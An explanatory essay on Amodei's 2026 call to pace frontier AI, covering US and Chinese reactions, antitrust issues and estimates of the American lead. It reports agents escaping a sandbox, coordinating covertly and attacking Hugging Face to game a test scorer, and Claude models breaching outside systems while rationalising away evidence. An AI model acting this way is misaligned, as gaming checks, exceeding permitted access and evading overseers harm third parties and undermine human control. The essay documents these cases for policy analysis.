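# The rejection by Washington and Beijing of Dario Amodei's 2026 call to pace frontier AI

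## The background to the dispute, up to 11 September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed slowing the development of the most capable artificial intelligence. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for outside assessors inside AI companies, common limits on how fast companies in democracies progress, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Within days President Donald Trump and China's foreign ministry had rejected the proposal.

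The proposal concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Pacing them means slowing how fast their capabilities improve, without halting training, so that safety work can keep up. The proposal's supporters worry about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, which may make each round of improvement faster than the last. They argue that capabilities growing this way may advance faster than the methods for detecting and correcting misbehaviour. They fear this could lead to loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system.

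### The companies and the governments

Former employees of OpenAI founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Its main American rivals are Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The best-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot. Anthropic's founders considered the race to build AI dangerous. Amodei says they joined it because staying out would deprive people of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. They also thought building it too fast would be reckless, he says, so the company set out to show that a careful developer could also succeed commercially. He acknowledges that this leads people to accuse Anthropic of hype and of "regulatory capture", the shaping of rules to suit the firms they bind.

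"Washington" refers to people who often disagree. The president directs the executive branch, but his remarks to reporters don't change any rule until an order or a department's decision follows. Commerce is the cabinet department that matters most here because it administers export controls, the US rules that restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Congress writes the laws, and its party leaders and committee chairs largely decide which bills reach a vote.

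Spokespeople for China's foreign ministry state the official position at regular briefings, usually in reply to a journalist. The commerce ministry speaks on trade and chip restrictions, and the Ministry of State Security, the main civilian intelligence agency, issues its own warnings. The state newspapers differ in authority. *People's Daily* is the organ of the Communist Party's Central Committee. *Global Times*, a tabloid from the same publishing group, is more combative, and its editorials can take stronger positions than the diplomats do. The Party controls these papers, but an article in one of them is not a state decision.

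### Amodei's earlier essays

In January 2026, Amodei still called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He argued that the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that if one company did not build it, others would do so nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies slowed down together, by agreement or by law, authoritarian states would continue. Amodei saw no way to persuade them to slow down too, because the technology was so valuable and there was no meaningful way to enforce an agreement.

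Amodei did leave room for "a slight moderation". Democracies could deny autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years, then use the time gained to build more carefully. On this view, how cautious the United States can be depends on the American lead, the time by which the best US models are ahead of the best Chinese ones. At home, Amodei wanted only limited rules until there was stronger evidence of danger, although he reported that AI was writing much of Anthropic's code and might be one or two years from building its successors by itself. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

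By June, Amodei judged that there was enough evidence to justify stricter regulation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at finding software flaws had alarmed the cybersecurity world that spring. Anthropic had until then backed laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei now asked for binding regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. Under his proposal, qualified third parties would test every model above a threshold of computing power for the risks of cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Amodei welcomed a June executive order from Trump as a step in this direction but asked for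 more.

None of this amounted to pacing, because a power to block releases controls only what reaches customers, and a company whose model failed the test could keep training a stronger one. Amodei wrote that harsher measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but he advised against adopting them before the evidence justified it.

### The quarrel with China in May and June

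The June essay also called for tighter export controls, which Anthropic and Chinese state media had already argued over. Anthropic had made its case in *2028* (2026), a policy paper of 14 May. It argued that frontier AI depends above all on advanced chips, and that companies in the United States and allied countries make the best ones. It cited an estimate that Huawei's chips would supply only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026. It also cited estimates that the best American models were at least several months ahead, but described Chinese labs as "not far behind". It attributed the narrow gap to Chinese researchers' talent, smuggled chips, the use of restricted chips in data centres outside China, and distillation.

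Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it copies some of its abilities. Developers routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic complained that Chinese labs were opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from American systems. The company also worried about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, because users can strip out the safeguards. Chinese labs release many of their models in this form. Amodei said in July that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban" on open-weight models, in a statement quoted by Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about the industry.

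The paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese developers have nearly caught up with the help of American chips. To reach the better outcome, Anthropic asked Washington to close gaps in its export controls, deter and punish unauthorised distillation, and promote exports of American AI.

It also argued that an American lead would help safety, because in a close race companies feel pressure to skip precautions and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic said it supported talks with Chinese experts on shared dangers, and that they were most likely to succeed while the United States kept a large advantage. A Chinese official could fairly read this as an offer to cooperate once China had fallen further behind.

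*Science and Technology Daily* replied in June with *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*. The newspaper belongs to China's science ministry, and Xi Jinping sent it a letter of congratulation on its fortieth anniversary. It therefore has official standing, but an article by unnamed staff reporters carries much less authority than a government statement. The reporters accused Anthropic of lobbying under the cover of research. They wrote that the company flattered itself by attributing Chinese progress to American chips and distillation, used political power against competitors by urging restrictions, and would profit directly from an export drive. They attributed all this to Anthropic's prices, citing a comparison in which its models cost two to three times as much as comparable OpenAI products and dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's.

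The charge of self-interest has some force, since Anthropic would gain from each measure it requested. But the reporters explicitly set aside the proposals' merits and offered no evidence against the claims about smuggling and fraudulent accounts. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, made a different criticism. The writer, who comes from an evangelical background, compared Anthropic's certainty about China to religious dogma and complained that the company was unwilling to consider contrary evidence.

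### The incidents of the summer

Until July the argument was mostly about what AI might do. Then, on 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out long computer tasks on their own, had escaped a closed test environment. They reached the internet and broke into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The agents were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards and were trying to raise their scores.

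OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their report of 26 August, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up work among themselves. Some 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Earlier accounts had mentioned only one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

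OpenAI had mistakenly given many of the agents impossible tasks, and the agents looked for a general way to fool the automated scorer. The investigators found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents recognised the attack as out of bounds and unethical, but joined because it would help the group. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own scores so that others could learn from the results.

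The investigators based these findings on six days at OpenAI's premises and more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators stated that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, except where they noted it. OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agrees on the central point that the models' actions were misaligned, meaning contrary to the goals of their assigned tasks.

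Anthropic then searched its own records and reported on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. The prompts had described the tests as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. Anthropic called this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and was somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped when it identified its target as real. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests.

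On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident from its own tests and withdrew its July judgement. It now found real misalignment, because the models had explained away evidence that they were on the live internet and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. When its researchers reran the newest model from points in the original record, it usually kept attacking, so the July stop may have been luck. In a simulated replication, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two later models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic said its incidents differed from the OpenAI case because each involved a single agent and none showed an attempt to evade oversight.

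Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a more limited pause, in which the company suspended the riskier training environments for several weeks, along with certain hacking tests, and had resumed most of the work by the end of August.

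### The employees' letter and a resignation

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading American AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but named no date or speed for a slowdown. They argued that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone at once. The published count of signatures passed 1,300. Signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Another signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that the labs should start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

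Company leaders supported the idea with differing urgency. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adapt, Axios reported. In its statement on the letter, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Anthropic went further on 31 August, saying it wanted a lawful and verifiable mechanism for pacing the whole field "as soon as possible". It distinguished such pacing, which requires coordination with government, from the caution that a company can exercise alone.

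The lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws agreed. In a letter of 4 September posted on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), they urged the frontier companies to work together on pacing and said coordination was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher on the Anthropic team that does the first stage of model training, announced on X that he was resigning. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, and said that the two were more intent on beating each other than on acting responsibly, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026) quotes him accusing AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with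 our lives". His post had passed 115 million views when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had left two months before his shares in the company would have vested. Giving up the shares made it harder to dismiss his warning as an attempt to talk up Anthropic's value, a suspicion that Coxon himself raised in an interview. The case for pacing still rested on the incident reports and on the companies' accounts of how much of their research AI was now doing, since his resignation added no new technical evidence.

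## What Amodei proposed on 12 September 2026

*We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared on a Saturday, four days after Coxon's post. Amodei began with the benefits he expects from AI, including cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. He wrote that he feels the urgency himself because his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He was willing to delay these benefits because he no longer believed that investing in risk prevention was enough. He argued that companies also had to slow the rate at which their models gained capabilities, although he expected that progress would "still seem fast".

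### The two reasons for changing course

His first reason was AI's growing role in AI research. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build the next generation of models. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, he said recursive self-improvement had begun at Anthropic and across the industry, though not yet in fully autonomous form. He argued that, if unrestrained, it could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI, and that companies should therefore pursue it very carefully, "if at all". He relied on what Anthropic and OpenAI had published about their own research, which outsiders could do little to check.

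The other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei granted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he argued that a more capable swarm of agents, equally misaligned, could have done catastrophic damage. Because capabilities were rising so quickly, he feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected the scale to keep growing if AI became more powerful without guardrails. He also wrote that the problem was not OpenAI's alone and that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

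Amodei presented the forecast as a worry and gave no calculation. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objected that he did not explain how agents misbehaving on a test range, with their safeguards deliberately off, would lead to control of the whole network within a year. This is a fair objection to the date, but a weaker one to the assumption that misalignment will persist as capabilities grow. In tests that Anthropic had disclosed three days earlier, its models released after Mythos 5 also showed severely harmful behaviour, though less often.

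### Why slow down in 2026 and not in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense then because it was unclear what anyone would do with the time. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception, manipulation or cyberattack. He compared slowing down to study their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote that current models do misbehave in ways researchers can examine, and called them an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

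The argument depends on timing. Researchers learn little from models too weak to misbehave in revealing ways, and a slowdown that begins after models can cause a catastrophe comes too late. Amodei thought 2026 fell between those two points. He believed that if a slowdown gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used it to advance alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

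In an interview reported in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, Amodei said that something bad is very unlikely to happen if companies build AI in the right way and very likely if they build it in the wrong way. His proposal assumes that the right way can be found. If alignment methods improved little in the added time, the slowdown would only postpone the danger.

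Mint lists four uses that Amodei named for the time gained by pacing: operational excellence, alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluation. The set-up errors at OpenAI and Anthropic that summer had shown the need for operational excellence, since better routines might have prevented them without any advance in the science. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, needs more scientific progress. Amodei wrote that "we still only understand a tiny fraction" of what happens there, as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. He also wanted to give the public more time to debate how society should use the technology.

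### Embedded evaluators

In the first step of Amodei's plan, each frontier company would give outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, ongoing, employee-like access to its models, training and safety practices. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment in both finished models and the training that produces them. A company can take this step alone, and Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to it. He named METR, which had taken part in the August investigation at OpenAI, as an example of a suitable organisation.

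The evaluators would have desks in Anthropic's offices, access badges and company laptops, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Their permissions would be mostly comparable to those of the company's own risk assessment teams. Amodei wrote that they could then check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company trains, deploys and safeguards its models the way it claims.

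Embedding evaluators inside the company goes further than the power to block releases that Amodei had requested in June, because the evaluators could also see training. They also matter for the rest of the plan, since a company is unlikely to slow down based on a rival's promise that it cannot check. The August investigation at OpenAI was a small version of the same arrangement, but the investigators arrived only after the attack, whereas embedded evaluators would already be there when something went wrong.

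Amodei cited banking as a precedent because regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. Karpf (2026) replied in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them, and that such monitoring fails without the threat of severe fines. In *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, the policy professional Aditya Sinha adds that a bank examiner works for the regulator. Anthropic would instead invite the evaluators itself, hold the contract with them and keep a "narrow" power to redact.

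Karpf also saw a problem with the evaluators' pay. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argued that evaluators earning a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earn would eventually apply for jobs there, while evaluators on similar salaries would be paid by Anthropic's investors. He compared the arrangement to the auditor Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud.

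The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* looked at personal ties. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Open Philanthropy's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei's sister.

These critics are right that the voluntary version is weak, because Anthropic could end the arrangement whenever it liked. But Amodei also called on governments to require the same access at every frontier company, which would prevent it from doing so. And the August investigation suggests that invited outsiders can still publish embarrassing findings.

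The call for a legal requirement drew a separate complaint. Il Foglio described it as a classic case of raising rivals' costs, in which a burden that Anthropic accepts voluntarily becomes an advantage once the state imposes it on everyone else. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argued that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of audits and a startup cannot. It also pointed out that Amodei had left out product liability, which would have cost Anthropic more because it grows with the harm a product does. The argument about startups is weaker because Amodei confined the requirement to frontier companies, so a startup with a less capable model would be exempt.

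### Coordination among companies in democratic countries

In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". In a passage quoted by The American Conservative, Amodei considered regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method, because a law also binds companies unwilling to cooperate. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, discusses the contents of such a law again. But legislation is slow and AI was advancing quickly, so he wanted companies to set voluntary standards meanwhile. The Indian Express reports that he expected this to go better with evaluators to verify compliance.

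Amodei defined pacing as taking adequate time to align and safeguard models, with outside evaluators confirming that this had happened. That suggests a limit under which a company moves on when its safety work is done, more than a fixed speed for everyone. TechRadar describes a series of checkpoints at which the evaluators might assess ongoing work.

The New Indian Express objects that a rule like this, which requires a particular certificate for each level of capability, would freeze the ranking of companies as it stood when the rule was adopted. That isn't obvious, because the leading company would reach each checkpoint first and so have to wait first, which should help those behind it. The objection is stronger if only the present leaders can afford certification.

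Agreements of this sort raise problems under competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. AI companies compete largely by improving their models, so agreeing to improve them more slowly reduces that competition, and subscribers may get less for their money.

Amodei acknowledged the problem and wrote that it would help for the US government to mediate such discussions "or at least enable" them. Officials would not have to take part, but they would need to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as CBS News quotes him. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the request more broadly, as permission for competing labs to discuss joint limits on the pace of development.

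If OpenAI tells its rivals how its agents learned to communicate, each of them can still choose its own speed. Pacing needs an agreement on limits, which takes that choice away. A waiver that covered only exchanges of safety information would therefore leave the companies exposed to antitrust claims over the central part of the plan. Townhall took the request for a waiver as a sign that Amodei knew the talks would otherwise be a Sherman Act problem, which is true and which he had said himself.

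### The measures aimed at China and the request for its cooperation

For the third step, Amodei asked the United States and other democratic governments to try, "to the extent this is possible", to coordinate with authoritarian ones, which mainly means China. The Indian Express reports that he thought a meaningful slowdown would eventually require Washington and Beijing to coordinate, but that American companies should not slow down unilaterally while Chinese labs were free to keep advancing.

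*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's reasons. He agreed with Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger" to the United States and the world. He expected projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party to run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to prevent. Even if they avoided those risks, he wrote, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

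Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, thought this claim was asserted more than demonstrated. Drones require factories, minerals and trained engineers as well as a good model, and a small lead on one kind of model does not necessarily give a country military superiority. He also accused Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control while treating Chinese AI as an obedient weapon. That accusation goes too far, because Amodei had considered both that Chinese developers might lose control of their systems and that they might keep it.

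To preserve the American lead, Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He wanted the government to crack down on chip smuggling and on remote access to data centres outside China. According to the Indian Express, he also wanted stronger protection against model theft and measures to stop Chinese companies from cheaply replicating frontier systems through unauthorised distillation. TechRadar reports that he proposed penalties for distillation.

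Anthropic had asked for most of this in May. In September, Amodei also wanted the restrictions to make a slowdown possible, a purpose he had already suggested in January. He called it "a key part of pacing" to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible".

He then argued that using the restrictions to widen the American lead over the next three to five years could give both sides more room to negotiate limits later. This makes sense for the United States, because a country far ahead can wait for the other. It is less clear why China would become more willing to accept limits that preserved its disadvantage. Bauschard cites a warning in a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

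The dates don't fit well together either. Amodei feared a swarm capable of seizing the internet within 6 to 12 months, but the lead that was supposed to help negotiations would take years to build. The plan therefore relies on its first two steps, and on whatever China might accept immediately, to address the danger he described most urgently. He partly allowed for this by writing that the steps need not happen strictly in order.

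The New Indian Express discusses the same difficulty using a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The preprint models the contest as a two-player race whose outcome depends on four quantities: the capability gap, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one of the four possible outcomes, called Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up.

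Sinha argues that Amodei feared this outcome and chose the wrong remedy. In the model, the outcome ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, and cutting its chip supply does not change that view. Yet by Sinha's count, Amodei wrote three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing incident data with Beijing. The model has only two players, so it leaves out a great deal, including competition among companies inside each country. But it helps identify a measure that would take little effort and that Amodei mentioned without developing, since evidence about incidents like the one at Hugging Face might change how Chinese officials judge their own risks.

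The wording of the request was another obstacle. In a letter to *The Straits Times*, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci, a freelance policy adviser, called it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after such descriptions as "authoritarian" and "grave danger". He cited a study in which negative portrayals of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperating against a common threat, though he acknowledged that it concerned public opinion and not the leaders who would make the decision. He thought Amodei might be right about export controls and still be unwise to put them at the front of an offer to cooperate.

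### What an agreement with China would contain

Amodei set out four levels of agreement, from easiest to hardest. The first is a ban on AI assistance for biological weapons. The second is testing of powerful models before release for cyber, biological and alignment risks. The third is an agreed "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and the fourth is a full pause, which he considered unlikely because compliance would be extremely hard to verify. He also called for a global standards body and admitted that giving it "real teeth" would not be easy, TechRadar reports.

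He modelled the speed limit on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated caps on nuclear missile launchers. The New Indian Express points out that satellites could count missiles, whereas a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Amodei conceded that limits on the inputs to AI development might be "gameable". Embedded evaluators could see what a data centre is doing, but this would solve the problem between the United States and China only if each government let assessors trusted by the other into its most secret laboratories.

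Sinha's better precedent is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but did not cover underground tests, which they could not. By that standard, the second level looks more practical than the third. Once a Chinese lab releases an open-weight model, American researchers can download it and run the tests themselves. They cannot test models still in training, which are the main subject of the speed limit.

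### The other companies' first responses

Sam Altman replied on X within a day. He agreed with Amodei on the need to pace the frontier and wrote that it had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. Outlook India reports that he also called independent evaluators with employee-like access a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt the practice. This was a firm commitment to the first step and went well beyond OpenAI's vague statement in July, but it did not commit the company to a particular limit on its progress.

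Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right." He later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from public deployment. Withholding them is close to the opposite of what Amodei wanted, because a company that keeps its strongest models to itself can still use them to build stronger ones. According to The New Indian Express, Musk had also been one of three executives whose phone calls to Trump in August stopped a proposed self-regulatory body for the industry. They argued that it would entrench the three leading labs.

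Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's call, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, indicated agreement. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports both responses but attributes no specific commitment to either man. Miller writes that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed "variations" of the proposal. None of the three named a rate, and Miller's description is more accurate than the headlines about an industry united behind a slowdown.

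OpenAI went further on coordination. On 14 September Altman said that it did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

On 18 September four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They alleged that the competitors had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their products, and asked for triple damages and an injunction. The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, treating Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. They argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew the legal risk, and that Altman's decision not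 to wait for one shows intent. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

The replies of 12 September are weak evidence of an agreement, particularly Musk's, since he went on to say that research would not slow. Lehane's statement is more useful to the plaintiffs because it describes actual joint work by three of the four defendants. Whether that work broke the law would depend on what they discussed, especially whether they had gone beyond sharing safety findings and agreed on how fast each would develop AI.

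## How large the American lead was, and how much slowing it allowed

Amodei and Trump both thought it would be dangerous for China to lead the world in AI. Trump concluded that the United States should not slow down at all because, as *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him, "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei concluded that American companies could slow down, but by no more than their lead, or Chinese projects that were not pacing themselves would overtake them. He wanted export controls and measures against distillation so that American companies could slow down more.

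His rule makes the size of the lead very important, because a country two years ahead could spend a year on safety work and stay in front, but a country two months ahead could not. Several organisations' estimates of the American lead in 2026 ranged from almost nothing to about nine months.

### The lead in months

The longest record comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines each model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. The top-scoring model has been American since 2023. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have reached the same scores seven months later on average, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months.

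On 1 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), a US government testing body, reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind. CAISI used a method from the design of school exams, treating models as students and tasks as questions. If model *i* has ability θᵢ and task *j* has difficulty δⱼ, the model's chance of success is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The chance is one half when ability equals difficulty. On this scale OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, which gives the American model well over ten times the odds of solving a given task.

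Moonshot's Kimi K3 surprised Silicon Valley when it appeared on 16 July. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, ranked it third in the world that month. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth as American companies released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, judged it to be at least four months behind the best closed models, and probably six.

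CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 only on hacking, and called their results preliminary. They asked models to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run code of its choosing, while the best American models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 did, however, complete the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

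The American lead was shrinking in hacking, a skill directly relevant to Amodei's fear of a swarm that takes over the internet. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, the UK institute found that two earlier Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

Other measurements showed almost no lead. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the performance gap as "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7% ahead in March. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record.

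### Why the measurements disagree

The Stanford figure compares scores on Arena (Rogelberg 2026), a website where users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Percentages are a poor way to compare these scores because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If the leader scores about 1,500, a 2.7% gap is roughly 40 points, which means users would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. But many everyday questions don't need a frontier model, so two models can get nearly equal votes even when one is much better at difficult work.

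In CAISI's results, the size of the American lead depends heavily on the choice of test. On three mathematics competitions, DeepSeek V4 scored 96% or 97%, within three points of GPT-5.5. These tests barely separate the leading models now, because they all get nearly everything right. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 scored 44%. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to compare models by the length of the tasks they can do, measured by the time a person would need, because longer tasks tend to be harder.

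Developers can also choose flattering benchmarks. On the ones DeepSeek reported, V4 was about level with American models only two months old. Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* compares public benchmarks to take-home tests, which are fairly easy to cheat on. CAISI committed to its list of tests in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model correctly.

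In *China is falling behind in the AI race*, The Decoder suspected CAISI of a political agenda and pointed out that CAISI's trend lines showed a widening gap while the Artificial Analysis index showed a roughly constant one. Outsiders can't check CAISI's private tests, so some caution about its trend is reasonable. Its eight-month estimate is easier to trust because Epoch's average is close to it.

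Cost further complicates the comparison. Thezvi noted that Kimi K3 earned its scores at maximum effort, typically using many more tokens (the small chunks of text that models process and bill for) than American models need for similar tests. A model with a low price per token can therefore still be expensive per finished task. DeepSeek V4 did better, costing less than an American model of similar ability on five of CAISI's seven cost comparisons, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

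The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured, as Kimi K3's fall from third to ninth shows. The gap is smallest just after a big Chinese release and grows until the next one. In November, the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 (Ahmed, 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

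None of these tests covers models that companies have built but not released. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that this hides part of the lead, since OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. The article adds two months to account for this, based on its writer's personal estimate. The best-supported figure for public models is seven months, so nine is a reasonable guess for the whole lead.

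### How long a lead would last

A simple model shows what such a lead allows. The following is an illustration, not a forecast. Let L be the lead in months, p the speed of American progress as a fraction of its old rate, and c the speed of Chinese progress on the same scale. After T months the gap is

L + (p − c)T.

If the American lead is 8 months (L = 8), American progress slows to half speed (p = 0.5) and Chinese progress is unchanged (c = 1), the lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after 16 months. If export controls also cut Chinese progress to three quarters of its old rate, the lead lasts 32 months. The table shows the same calculation for Epoch's minimum and average and for the nine-month guess, with American progress at half speed in every case.

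| Lead at the start | Lead gone if c = 1 | Lead gone if c = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | after 8 months | after 16 months |
| 7 months | after 14 months | after 28 months |
| 9 months | after 18 months | after 36 months |

These periods are longer than the time that safety researchers would gain. After 14 months at half speed, American models are where they would otherwise have been after seven, so the slowdown has delayed dangerous capabilities by seven months. In general, working at a fraction p of full speed for T months causes a delay of (1 − p)T months. If Chinese progress doesn't change, a lead of L months lasts L/(1 − p) months, so the total delay is L months however much the companies slow down, which is Amodei's rule.

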